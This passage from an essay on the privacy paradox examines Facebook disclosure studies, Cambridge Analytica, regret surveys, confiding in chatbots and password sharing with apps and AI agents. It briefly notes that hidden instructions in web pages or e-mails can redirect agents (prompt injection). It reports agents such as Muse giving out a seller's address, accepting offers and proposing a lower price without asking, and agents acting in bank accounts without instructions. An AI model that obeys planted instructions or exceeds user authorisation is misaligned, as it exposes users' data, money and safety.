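Acquisti and Gross collected usable survey responses from 294 people, 209 of them Facebook members. To avoid prompting respondents to think about privacy, they mixed their privacy questions with others on subjects such as the economy and terrorism. Respondents still rated the importance of privacy policy in public debate at 5.4 out of 7, slightly above terrorism.

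Among the undergraduates most concerned about threats to their privacy, 89.74% had joined Facebook, only slightly less than the figure of about 93% for all undergraduates in the sample. Graduate students and staff who were more concerned were significantly less likely to be members. Perhaps concern keeps people from joining only when the reward is modest. Undergraduates who stayed off the site would have missed much of what their classmates were doing, while staff would have missed little.

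The researchers also asked how much people would worry in particular scenarios. In one, a stranger knew where they lived and which classes they took. In another, strangers could easily find out their sexual orientation, their current partner's name and their political views five years later. The table compares members who gave the highest possible worry rating with members in general.

| Information on the profile | All members | Members most worried about this exposure |
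|---|---|---|
| Home address | 24% | almost 22% |
| Class schedule | 42% | almost 40% |
| Sexual orientation | 59% | just over 48% |
| Partner's name | 28% | 21% |
| Political views | 53% | almost 47% |

The figures for all members count only those who said the information was complete and accurate. The most worried members shared somewhat less about their private lives, but hardly less about where a stranger could find them. This pattern is better evidence of a paradox than the membership figures, because the worry and the disclosure concern the same facts. The researchers checked the survey answers against the profiles, and 78% matched exactly.

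Many members, however, were mistaken about who could see them. By default, anyone at the same college could read a profile and anyone on Facebook could find it in a search. Among members who had kept the default settings or did not know what they were, more than half thought that tens of thousands of people or fewer could search for them, when the true number was in the millions. A third of respondents believed it would be difficult or impossible for outsiders to get into a college's network. A student who believed this could sincerely fear strangers and still post her address on Facebook.

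Members also showed signs of the optimism described earlier. They rated the privacy risk to other members at 4.92 out of 7 but their concern about their own privacy on the site at 3.60.

Taking part in the survey led some people to restrict who could see their profiles. Nine participants did so afterwards, compared with two people in a comparison group. The numbers are small, but they fit what Marreiros and colleagues found about dormant concern. It is hard to see how present bias could explain the change, since the survey didn't make the reward or the harm come any sooner.

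### Fewer strangers and more silent listeners

The 2006 survey covered students early in their time on Facebook. *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) followed 5,076 early members of the same university's network until 2011. Roughly once a year, the researchers recorded what each profile showed to an account in the network with no friends on the site.

At first, Facebook members shared less and less with strangers, for every type of information the researchers examined. Then, between 2009 and 2010, public sharing of several types of information rose sharply. Stutzman and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in Facebook's interface and default settings. By May 2011, public sharing of most types of information had not fallen back to its earlier level.

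The early decline is evidence against the idea that people care about privacy only in surveys, but it doesn't show that members learned from experience. Many were undergraduates in 2005 and would have been looking for jobs a few years later, which is a good reason to hide party photos. Facebook also began to admit people from outside schools and colleges in 2006, so the potential audience grew to include parents and employers.

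While members were hiding information from strangers, they were revealing more to their Facebook friends and, as a result, to what the researchers call "silent listeners": Facebook itself, the makers of third-party apps and, indirectly, advertisers. The evidence for this increase is qualitative, because the yearly records covered only what strangers could see. Stutzman and colleagues suggest that detailed settings for friends and strangers may have made members feel in control and distracted them from the company, much as Brandimarte and colleagues found in their experiments.

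The rewards of sharing offer a simpler explanation. A member who hides her photos from strangers loses almost no attention, since strangers were not commenting on them. To hide them from Facebook, she would have to stop posting them there and would lose the attention they get from her friends. Even someone with no present bias could therefore reasonably hide photos from strangers while continuing to share them with Facebook.

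### The Cambridge Analytica quiz

A personality quiz is fun now and can cause harm later. The best-known example is "thisisyourdigitallife", the Facebook app that supplied data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app's operators also paid users a small fee to answer survey questions. According to the FTC, almost half of the users at first refused to hand over their Facebook profile information.

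The operators then promised users in a notice that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The FTC alleged that this was false because the app collected users' Facebook IDs, which anyone could use to identify them. According to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*, an FTC commissioner said in the agency's unanimous opinion that nobody disputed this.

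The FTC (2019) estimates that the app took data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, or roughly 200 friends per user. Facebook's own estimate was up to 87 million people. An algorithm turned the data into personality scores. The FTC says the company and its partners matched these scores with US voter records, and that Cambridge Analytica used the results for voter profiling and targeted advertising. The users and their friends lost control of their data whether or not the advertising changed anyone's vote.

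The case is weaker evidence of present bias than it first appears. Many users protected themselves by initially refusing when the request was explicit. If they later agreed because of the notice, they were acting on false information about the harm, and a perfectly patient person could have done the same.

The friends had made no choice about the quiz. Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. The quiz's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, kept that access by adapting an app he already had. Present bias can make a user less likely to protect friends' data, but it can't explain why the friends themselves lost control of it.

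Suppose the fee and the fun of taking the quiz are worth 5 to a user immediately, her own expected later harm is 4, and each of her 200 friends faces an expected harm of 0.1. The total expected harm is 24, far more than the benefit. But if she counts only her own harm, she takes the quiz even without present bias, because 5 is more than 4.

Now suppose she gives each unit of harm to a friend a fraction *a* of the weight she gives a unit of harm to herself. Without present bias, she refuses if 4 + 20*a* is more than 5, which requires *a* to be above 0.05. With β at 0.6, she refuses only if 0.6 × (4 + 20*a*) is more than 5, which requires *a* to be above about 0.22. With present bias, then, she must care more than four times as much about harm to her friends before she refuses. This assumes she knows that the app will take her friends' data, which many users probably did not know.

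### What people regret posting

Regret might seem more direct evidence of present bias, because people who regret a post have changed their minds about it. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues collected stories of regret through two online surveys in 2011, along with interviews and diaries. In the first survey, 66 of 321 Facebook users (21%) said they had regretted a post. In the second, 492 people who had regretted a post answered questions about the one they regretted most.

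The regretted posts often dealt with alcohol, drugs, sex, religion or politics, or expressed strong feelings. Some people had wanted to seem cool or funny. Others had been furious with a partner, a customer or an employer. Strong positive feelings also caused trouble. One woman happily announced that she was dating a classmate, and her parents heard about it and disapproved. Several respondents had been drinking. One described posting as "like an involuntary action" and had no particular purpose.

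A YouGov survey described by Social Media Today had similar results. People most often made mistakes when they were busy and replied too quickly, and they often regretted messages written at home late at night or after drinking. People may write more of their posts late at night, so this doesn't show that those posts are especially risky. Testing that would require comparing the share of posts people regret at different times of day.

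How soon people felt regret varied widely. One user regretted complaining about a job interview as soon as she pressed "share", because she remembered that some former employers were among her Facebook friends. A mother who accidentally uploaded an intimate video along with a video of her daughter's first steps found out from the comments the next day. Others felt regret when a relative, a boss or a former partner reacted.

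### How often posts cost people jobs or relationships

Some of the consequences were serious. One respondent said he lost his job because he had posted a photo of himself smoking a hookah. Another shared her religious beliefs under a name that people connected with her business, and those who disagreed gave the business bad reviews. One man posted on Facebook that he had arrived at a club with friends, and the boyfriend of a woman in the group concluded that she was cheating and broke up with her. In a divorce case, a husband gave the court a screenshot of his wife's post about her new job.

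Wang and colleagues mention news reports of a high school teacher who had to resign over a picture of herself with a glass of wine and a mug of beer, and of a baseball mascot performer who lost his job after criticising his team. In 2006, Acquisti and Gross had already cited similar reports of students whose university disciplined them over party photos on Facebook.

These cases show that people can lose a job or a relationship over a post, but not how often this happens. *Internet Regrets Hit One In Five Americans Who Post on Social Media* (Patrick, 2011) reports a poll in which 18% of Americans said they regretted something they had posted online, close to the 21% in Wang and colleagues' first survey. These surveys measure regret, which includes a great deal of mild embarrassment, so they don't show what share of users lost anything important.

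These examples could overstate or understate the risk of posting. Newspapers report the teacher who had to resign and ignore the thousands whose holiday photos caused no trouble, while surveys miss applicants who never learn that they were rejected because of a post. Most of the stories also concern recent posts, so they are poor evidence about whether a post will do damage many years later, which is the danger people usually have in mind when they warn teenagers that the internet never forgets.

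### What regret proves

Wang and colleagues connect regretted posts with hyperbolic discounting and immediate gratification, and at least one participant's story fits this well. A man knew that calling some people losers in a post would hurt someone and that he would probably regret it, but he gave this too little weight, saying that "at that time I just didn't care".

Yet strong emotion could explain this without any present bias. Suppose venting is worth 2 to someone when he is calm and 8 when he is angry, and the post will cause harm worth 6. Even with no present bias (β = 1), he will post when angry, because 8 is more than 6. The next day, when he is calm, he can't see why posting seemed worth it. His anger changed the size of the reward, whereas present bias would reduce the weight he gives to later harm on calm days too. Because anger fades, a short wait might help an angry person even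 if he has no present bias. The researchers went on to test a ten-second delay before posting.

Most of the other stories look more like mistakes about the audience. The woman who complained about her interview had forgotten who was on her friends list. A man who posted party photos did not know his profile was public. Another user wrote about his daughter's boyfriend without knowing that the boyfriend could see the post through a mutual friend. These people realised who could see their posts only after posting, so a person with no present bias would have regretted the same posts.

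The design of the sites makes such mistakes easy. Ellison, Vitak and colleagues (2009) explain that social network sites can hide who sees a disclosure, because posts last, other people can search for them and many readers leave no sign of their visit. The sites also bring together groups that a person would normally keep apart, which researchers call context collapse, so a joke that suits old school friends also reaches an aunt and a manager.

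Regret can also follow a reasonable gamble. Someone might write 500 posts that each give her pleasure worth 1, one of which also causes harm worth 100. She would regret that one, but she would still be 400 ahead, and if she had known the odds in advance, she would have been right to keep posting. Asking people about their most regretted post, as the second survey did, captures the harmful post and leaves out the rest.

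The article describes these causes but doesn't give the share of regrets due to each, so we can't tell from it how much present bias contributes. Researchers could learn more by asking people before they post how likely they are to regret it. Someone who expects to regret a post and publishes it anyway is much more likely to be showing present bias than someone who is surprised by the reaction. But the person who expected regret might also have decided that an hour of amusement was worth some embarrassment later.

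In *The Post that Wasn't*, Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues studied 18 Facebook users and found that they sometimes withheld a post when they could have limited who saw it. They might have shared some of these posts with the right audience. A person can therefore share too much with one group and too little with another, and a study of regretted posts will find only the oversharing.

### Telling a chatbot what one would not tell a friend

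A chatbot seems to remove the risk that caused much of the trouble on Facebook, since no relative or manager is reading. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. About a third of users in every age group under 65 said they used them for companionship. Among those aged 65 and over, the figure was 28%, although that group was small.

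Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, studied what might lead people to confide in AI, using a 2025 survey of 2,400 generative AI users in Japan by the advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings. In the survey, 289 respondents (12%) ticked a statement that they had consulted an AI about things they could not tell other people.

Shibuya then divided the respondents by whether they said they used AI partly because it isn't human, so they didn't have to worry about what it thought of them, and by whether they said they felt its reasoning resembled their own.

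| Respondents | Number | Confided something they could not tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither view | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| Similar reasoning only | 262 | 16.8% |
| No worry about judgement only | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both views | 61 | 52.5% |

People in the last group were about six times as likely to have confided as people in the first (52.5% versus 8.9%). Shibuya describes the difference as an eleven-fold increase in the likelihood of disclosure, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare the number of people who did something with the number who didn't. In the last group, 32 people had confided and 29 had not, so the odds were about 1.10. In the first group they were 176 to 1,810, or about 0.097. Dividing 1.10 by 0.097 gives roughly the reported odds ratio of 11.35.

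This is still a large difference, though it is based on only 61 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 6.71 to 19.20. Feeling free from judgement seems to matter much more than similar reasoning. Holding both views adds little beyond their separate effects, since adding the two increases to 8.9% gives 48.6%, close to the 52.5% in the table.

Shibuya's measure of these views probably exaggerates the link. Saying that you use AI because you needn't worry about its opinion is close to saying that you tell it embarrassing things. Some respondents may also tick more boxes than others, which would make any two statements appear related. And as Shibuya acknowledges, people who have already confided in an AI may come to feel that it reasons as they do. Even if both views encourage people to confide, most of the 289 people who had confided something held neither.

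Shibuya suggests that the findings help explain the privacy paradox, but the study did not measure privacy concern. The findings do show why someone who cares about privacy might still confide in a chatbot. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger distinguished concern about other people from concern about institutions. A man who tells a chatbot about debts he can't discuss with his wife or friends keeps the debts secret from the people whose opinion he fears most, but he also gives a company a written record. He may care about both kinds of privacy and still think that privacy from people he knows matters more at that moment.

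### Whether users know what happens to their chats

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's provider used those conversations to train its models, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou, who works for the company Profound, concludes that the gap between concern and action is mainly an information problem.

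The main evidence is a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was how many of five protective tools a person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using the assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more tools than people who did not. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more tools.

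Zou calls knowledge the dominant predictor, but this is based on comparing the difference between knowing and not knowing with a single step on the concern scale. Two steps of concern predict the same difference of 0.34 tools as knowledge does, and going from the lowest rating to the highest predicts a difference of 0.67. The results therefore support the claim that knowledge matters, but not the stronger claim that concern doesn't.

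The survey results also don't show that telling people about the policy would lead them to protect themselves. A careful user may instead learn about training when she opens the settings to delete her history. Together, the factors in the regression account for only 18% of the variation in how many tools people had used. Present bias could account for some of the rest, but the survey did not measure impatience.

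Zou also asked respondents to choose between imaginary subscription plans with different prices and privacy features. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24. The exact amounts mean little, because nobody had to pay them and the estimates leave out choices in which people wanted neither plan. But the large gap between them fits Shibuya's finding. If people confide in a chatbot because no person is there to judge them, they have good reason not to want a person reading the conversation later.

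### When private chats appeared in search results

In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google searches could turn up thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some of them about users' mental health and relationships. The conversations came from a sharing feature, not a break-in at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When users created a link to share a conversation, they could tick a box to make it "discoverable". Smaller text underneath explained that this would allow the conversation to appear in web searches.

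Every user whose conversation appeared this way had ticked the box, so they had all technically consented. Some may have wanted an audience, but probably not everyone who described a personal crisis meant to publish it. OpenAI's head of security said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. A user who wanted to send a conversation to a friend, or save it for herself, could easily have ticked the box without picturing strangers reading it.

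Impatience may have played a part, since reading the smaller text took a few seconds and the link was ready to send. Still, the mistake closely resembles that of Facebook users who forgot that their former employers were on their friends list. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and began working with search engines to remove the pages, but it could not recover copies that others had already saved.

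## Why people give apps and AI agents their passwords

Someone who gives an app her password exposes everything in the account and lets the app do almost anything she could do there. This is more than the ChatGPT users whose conversations turned up in Google searches had exposed, which was only those conversations. People have been giving out their passwords this way for about twenty years, first to e-mail and budgeting services and now to AI agents. Whether impatience explains this depends partly on whether they had another way to get what they wanted.

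### What an app can do with a password or a token

Suppose a budgeting app needs a customer's bank statements. If she gives it her username and password, the app logs in to the bank's website as her and copies the figures from the pages. This is called screen scraping. The bank receives the correct password and can't be sure whether the customer or a program entered it.

With scoped access, the app gets a token instead, as the photo-printing service did. The app identifies itself whenever it uses the token, and the bank checks each request against what she approved.

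| | Password | Scoped access |
|---|---|---|
| What the app stores | The password, in readable or recoverable form | A token |
| What the app can do | Almost anything the customer can do once logged in | Only what she approved, such as reading balances |
| How she withdraws access | She changes the password, which cuts off every app that uses it | She switches off that one app |
| What the bank can see | A log-in that looks like the customer's own | Which app is asking, and for what |

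A thief can steal a token as well as a password, but a stolen token works only within its limits. The bank can also cancel one app's tokens after a break-in without locking out the customer.

An AI agent can also use an account without knowing its password. Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust* (2026) defines an agent's credential as a login, a token or a session. A session is the logged-in state that a browser maintains so that the user doesn't have to enter her password on every page. An agent that controls her browser can use her session to click on anything she could. Keeping the password secret is therefore only part of the protection. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a tool that hides passwords from agents, but an agent that has logged in can still do damage if nothing limits its actions.

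### From address books to bank accounts

In the 2000s, Facebook, LinkedIn and other social networks asked new members for their e-mail passwords so that the sites could search their address books for people they knew. The reward was immediate, because a new member could find dozens of friends in a minute instead of looking them up one by one. By about 2008, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had begun to let sites read an address book without the password.

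Some companies kept asking for passwords. Until 2019, Facebook asked some new users for their e-mail passwords to confirm that the addresses were theirs. That April, it admitted that it had uploaded the contacts of up to 1.5 million of these people without their permission, and said it had done so unintentionally. A link sent to the address would have confirmed this without giving Facebook access to anyone's contacts.

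Budgeting services did the same with banks. Yodlee, founded in 1999, and later Mint collected customers' bank logins and used them to show all their accounts on one page. Many apps now use an intermediary such as Plaid, which connects them to thousands of banks. In 2021, Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle a lawsuit by users who said its login screens looked like those of their banks and that it had taken more data than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing. If the users were right, some of them believed they were giving their password only to the bank, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept for convenience.

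Large American banks have since moved much of this traffic to token-based connections. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to give customers a right to such connections. The rule would have required banks to share a customer's data free of charge with any app she authorised, without relying on her password. The app could have collected only the data its service reasonably needed, and would have had to ask for her permission again after a year.

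Banking groups sued over the rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau came to oppose its own rule and began rewriting it. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the rewrite was finished. This left the terms of access largely to agreements between banks, intermediaries and apps. If a customer's bank and app have no such agreement, giving the app her password may be the only way to connect it to her account.

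### Chocolate and small payments

Two experiments are often cited as evidence that people give up security for almost nothing. Both are weaker evidence than they sound.

In *Trick with Treat*, Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2016) sent interviewers to question 1,208 passers-by in Luxembourg about computer security and ask each for their password. Everyone got chocolate, but at different points in the interview.

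| When people received the chocolate | Share who gave a password |
|---|---|
| After the interview | 29.8% |
| At the start | 39.9% |
| Just before the password question | 47.9% |

The chocolate was a gift, so people who already had it could refuse to reveal a password and still eat it. Present bias therefore does not explain the increase, because no one would lose an immediate reward by refusing. Happ and colleagues explain it by reciprocity, the social rule that people should return a favour. The timing is consistent with this, since people probably feel most obliged just after receiving a gift.

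The researchers also did not check whether the passwords were real. Someone who feels obliged to help but doesn't want to reveal her password has a good reason to make one up, so the gift may have increased the number of false passwords as well as real ones. Even a real password is of limited use to a stranger who doesn't know which account it opens. The experiment shows that a small gift makes people more cooperative, but not that nearly half of them would give away access to an account.

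Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About the Benjamins*, recorded what people did as well as what they said. They advertised a chance to get paid for doing nothing on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for small payments. Workers who accepted learned they had to download a program and run it on their own computer for an hour. The researchers did not tell them what the program did, and the workers could not know it was harmless. The payment rose each week.

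| Payment | People who viewed the task | Share who ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% |

Running an unknown program can be as dangerous as giving away a password, because a malicious one could record every password the user types. In a survey of people who had run an unknown program, 70% said they knew that running such programs was dangerous.

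The one-cent result comes from people who were already looking for tiny payments on a site where a few cents was ordinary pay. The cover story also said the program was part of a computing project at Carnegie Mellon University, which may have reassured them. Even at a dollar, more than half of the people who saw the offer turned it down.

The rise from 22% to 43% shows that people were weighing the payment against something, either the risk or just the inconvenience. Both privacy calculus theory and the beta-delta model predict this. The payment came an hour after the program started, while any harm from a malicious program could have come at any time, so the experiment can't show whether people ran the program because they thought the risk was low or because they were impatient. The researchers could have tested this by asking some workers to commit a week in advance to running the program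 for the same payment, then letting them reconsider on the day.

### Agents that become more useful with more access

A general-purpose AI agent can use nearly all of a person's data, whereas a budgeting app needs only one kind. OpenClaw, a free agent that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can read and send messages, book restaurants, browse the web and run commands. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Goldman (2026) reported in February that it had gained a devoted following within weeks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told her that such systems become "more fun and interesting" as users give them more access, and also more dangerous. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and the agent may follow them while using its owner's accounts.

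More than 370,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by the time of *Assistant or Actor?*, a study by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026). A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the count measures interest rather than use. Early users were also unusual, because getting OpenClaw to work takes some technical skill. Someone willing to spend an evening on that is unlikely to share a password just to save ten minutes.

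Meta's Muse is aimed at a much wider public. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that downloads of Muse have "skyrocketed" since it launched in September 2026. Muse works inside the user's other apps and prompts the user for permission to access them.

It isn't always clear what users have agreed to. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had been monitoring the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesman replied that the feature is optional and that users have to turn on two settings. Apple has since announced new controls, saying that agents can access messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this.

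The common compromise of giving broad access immediately and narrowing it later also works less well with agents. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent connected to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that the user can't take back what it has already seen. Switching to a limited connection a week later still restricts what the agent can do, but it does little to protect the user's privacy. Much of the data also belongs to other people, since an agent that reads an inbox reads what friends and relatives have written.

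### How many people share their logins

Most figures on how often people give logins to AI come from companies that sell protection against it. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 16% of employees share login credentials and passwords with AI tools, and 29% share confidential company documents. Okta, which sells login security, surveyed 492 office workers, so the 16% figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The question also covered chatbots and writing assistants, so some respondents may have pasted a password into a chat without asking an agent to use it.

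Dashlane, which sells password managers, surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 heads of IT and security in the United States, the United Kingdom and France. According to Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026), 72% of businesses had a security incident related to AI agents' credentials or access in the past year.

Unlike Okta's figure, that one counts businesses rather than people, so a company with 10,000 careful employees and one careless one can be among the 72%. It also combines credential problems with access problems, and an agent can have too much access even if no one shared a password. Dashlane benefits if IT managers find the number alarming. The survey is reasonable evidence that companies are having trouble controlling agents, but it does not show how often workers give away passwords or why.

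Employees also have different incentives from people using their own accounts. In *'The risks of AI spread faster'*, Moore (2026) summarises Dashlane's finding as workers handing over logins to make their jobs easier. A worker who does this saves her own time while her employer bears most of the risk, so she might do it without any present bias, like the MIT students who gave away their friends' e-mail addresses for pizza.

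### The buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Muse handle the sale. Within a day, a buyer he had never heard of was outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup, given out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent him a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there.

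Robb traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the error.

By this account, the trouble came from a permission that let Muse do too much, rather than from a shared password. Robb could withdraw the permission, and he later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. But he also needed a limit on when Muse could reveal the address, such as only after he had approved the buyer. Hiding the address completely would not have been a good solution, since a buyer picking up a keyboard has to know where to go.

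Tapping "always allow" once saves a user many later interruptions, but in the beta-delta model present bias doesn't make that saving more attractive relative to the expected harm. Both are in the future, so β reduces them equally. Suppose that approving each action separately would take a seller five minutes over the coming month, and that the expected harm from "always allow" is equivalent to losing eight minutes. If β is 0.6, the saving feels like 3 minutes and the harm like 4.8, so he should refuse, just as he would with no present bias.

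Present bias could still matter in two ways. Finding out what "always allow" covers takes effort just when the seller wants to get the listing up. Narrowing the permission later also takes effort on the day he does it, so he may keep putting it off. Robb's own, simpler explanation is that he misunderstood what he had agreed to. A perfectly patient person could have made the same mistake.

He is also not a typical user. Testing new products is his job, and he called himself "a guinea pig" going into the experiment. He has since been trying another company's agent, and he says he would consider turning Muse back on.

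### What students regretted

Pochampally and colleagues studied similar surprises in a controlled setting. They paid 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech $20 each to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw in a session of about 45 minutes. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how successful the task had been, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

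| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the e-mail without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. One of them had told the agent to send the e-mail once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

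The researchers call this "delegation regret". The user is unhappy because the agent did something she would not have authorised, even though it did it well. Robb's case fits this fairly closely, apart from the price error.

The students' unanimity is limited evidence, because the question asked them to name a problem and the missing preview was an obvious one. The e-mail also got the lowest rating for success, so some students may have been unhappy with the message itself. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only one task involved contacting another person. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether students objected because the e-mail could not be unsent, because someone else would read it, or for some other reason. The comparison with the submission task is particularly loose because the researchers classed that task as irreversible and high-stakes, but the agent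 only told students which file to submit and left them to submit it.

The students did not regret sharing any credentials either. They never had to decide whether to trust OpenClaw with real documents or a real e-mail account, because the researchers had supplied made-up documents and a test account. Afterwards the students were somewhat hesitant about using it with their own accounts (3.85 out of 5), but they were more inclined to say they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45).

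The researchers argue, plausibly, that students would object more strongly if the accounts were real. But students with real accounts would also have to approve one message after another for months, and a 45-minute session shows little of how tedious that becomes. Robb had also expected to be asked, but he had tapped "always allow". Wanting to approve every important action may be another stated preference that people don't follow once it takes up their time.

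### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing sources, that major American banks have found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. Bank executives said they often can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent, or even authorised it.

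The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no number of accounts, so it can't show how common this is. The sources say Morgan Stanley has begun to block agents, but the bank told Mills that it had not observed any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Both can be true if the agents it blocks are doing what customers asked.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest US banks now block customers' AI agents from using the customers' logins. Outside agents may view accounts but not move money on their own. Mills found that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken.

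In the same month, Bank of America e-mailed customers asking them not to give their usernames and passwords to AI agents. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes the bank's warning to those who do so anyway: "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access." Keverenge adds that the warning does not override federal protection against unauthorised transfers.

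That protection comes from a federal rule, Regulation E, and is weaker for people who share their logins. The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person makes without the customer's authority and without any benefit to her. But if she gave that person her login, the transfer generally does not count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if, for example, a relative or colleague she gave it to goes beyond what she allowed.

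Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay a $200 electricity bill and it sends $2,000. If the rule treats the agent like a relative, she has no right to get the money back from the bank. If a criminal steals her login from the company behind the agent, she has a much stronger claim, because she never gave the criminal her login. Her loss would usually be limited to $50 if she reported the theft within two business days of learning of it. Bank of America's sentence, read literally, covers both cases, but a bank's terms cannot take away rights that federal law gives the customer.

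How the rule applies to agents is uncertain. It refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person. But OpenClaw runs on the customer's own computer, so there may be no such company, and a court could decide that the customer made the transfer herself. Sam Liccardo, a member of Congress, wants lawmakers to settle who is liable when agents exceed their authority, according to his post reproduced in the discussion thread *Bank of America* (LampLighter, 2026).

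### Impatience or no other way in

Suppose an agent that pays bills would save a customer an hour, and giving it her password carries an expected loss of 15 minutes. If her bank has no limited connection that allows payments, she can share the password or do without the agent. She will share it whether her β is 0.6 or 1, so her choice doesn't show whether she is present-biased. If the bank then adds a payment connection that takes ten minutes to set up, a customer with β at 1 will switch to it. One with β at 0.6 will go on using her password, because the expected loss feels like only nine minutes to her.

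The early address-book imports are poor evidence of present bias, because members who wanted to find their friends quickly often had no safer way to do it than sharing a password. The same is true of customers who want an outside agent to move money at a bank that permits only read access. Banks that block agents' logins remove the dangerous option without giving these customers a safer one, although some may decide they don't mind paying their bills themselves.

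Present bias is a better explanation when a safer connection exists, does what the user wants and takes only a little longer. For example, a customer might give an agent her full bank login to get a chart of her spending, although she knows that her bank offers a read-only connection. Even then, she may think the risk is too small to justify the trouble. The banks could use their own records to count how many of the agents they detected did nothing but view accounts that already offered read-only access. If most did, a lack of safer options could not be the main reason, but the banks would still need to ask those customers whether they knew about the safer connection.

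## When disclosure is a reasonable trade or there is no real choice

Sharing a password may be a sensible choice if the danger is small or there is no safer option. Anyone who claims that a person acts against her own interests by sharing one has to show that she loses more than she gains and that she had a better option.

### Why some economists trusted people's choices

Privacy calculus theory, which goes back to work by Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe in the 1970s, treats disclosure much like a purchase. A person can dislike giving a shop her address and still give it, just as she can dislike paying rent and still pay it. A survey of privacy concern therefore measures her reluctance to disclose but not how much she values what she gets in return.

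The theory is hard to disprove if a researcher infers the benefits from the disclosure itself. Lünich and colleagues add that it does not explain why most people conclude that the benefits are larger.

George Stigler and Richard Posner, both associated with the University of Chicago, had a more confident view of disclosure. Stigler claimed in 1980 that in voluntary transactions "the efficient amount of information will be provided", as long as the usual conditions of competition hold (quoted in Cofone). On this view, some people like privacy more than others, and each person discloses about as much as suits them.

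Lin (2022) explains in *Valuing intrinsic and instrumental preferences for privacy* that both men saw privacy mainly as a way to avoid a worse deal. A reckless driver, for example, hides her record from an insurer to avoid a higher premium. If that is all privacy is for, a person needs only a fair estimate of what she would lose by disclosing. But the argument assumes that she knows roughly what she is giving up, that she can refuse, and that the loss falls on her and not on someone else.

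### What identity theft costs the average person

*Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) reports a US Justice Department survey in which 9.1% of residents aged 16 or over had been victims of identity theft in the previous year. Most victims lost no money of their own, often because a bank or card company repaid them. The 12.5% who were still out of pocket when interviewed had lost an average of $790, with a median of $100.

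Multiplying the chance of being a victim, the chance that a victim is out of pocket and the average loss gives the expected loss per resident:

0.091 × 0.125 × $790 ≈ $9 a year

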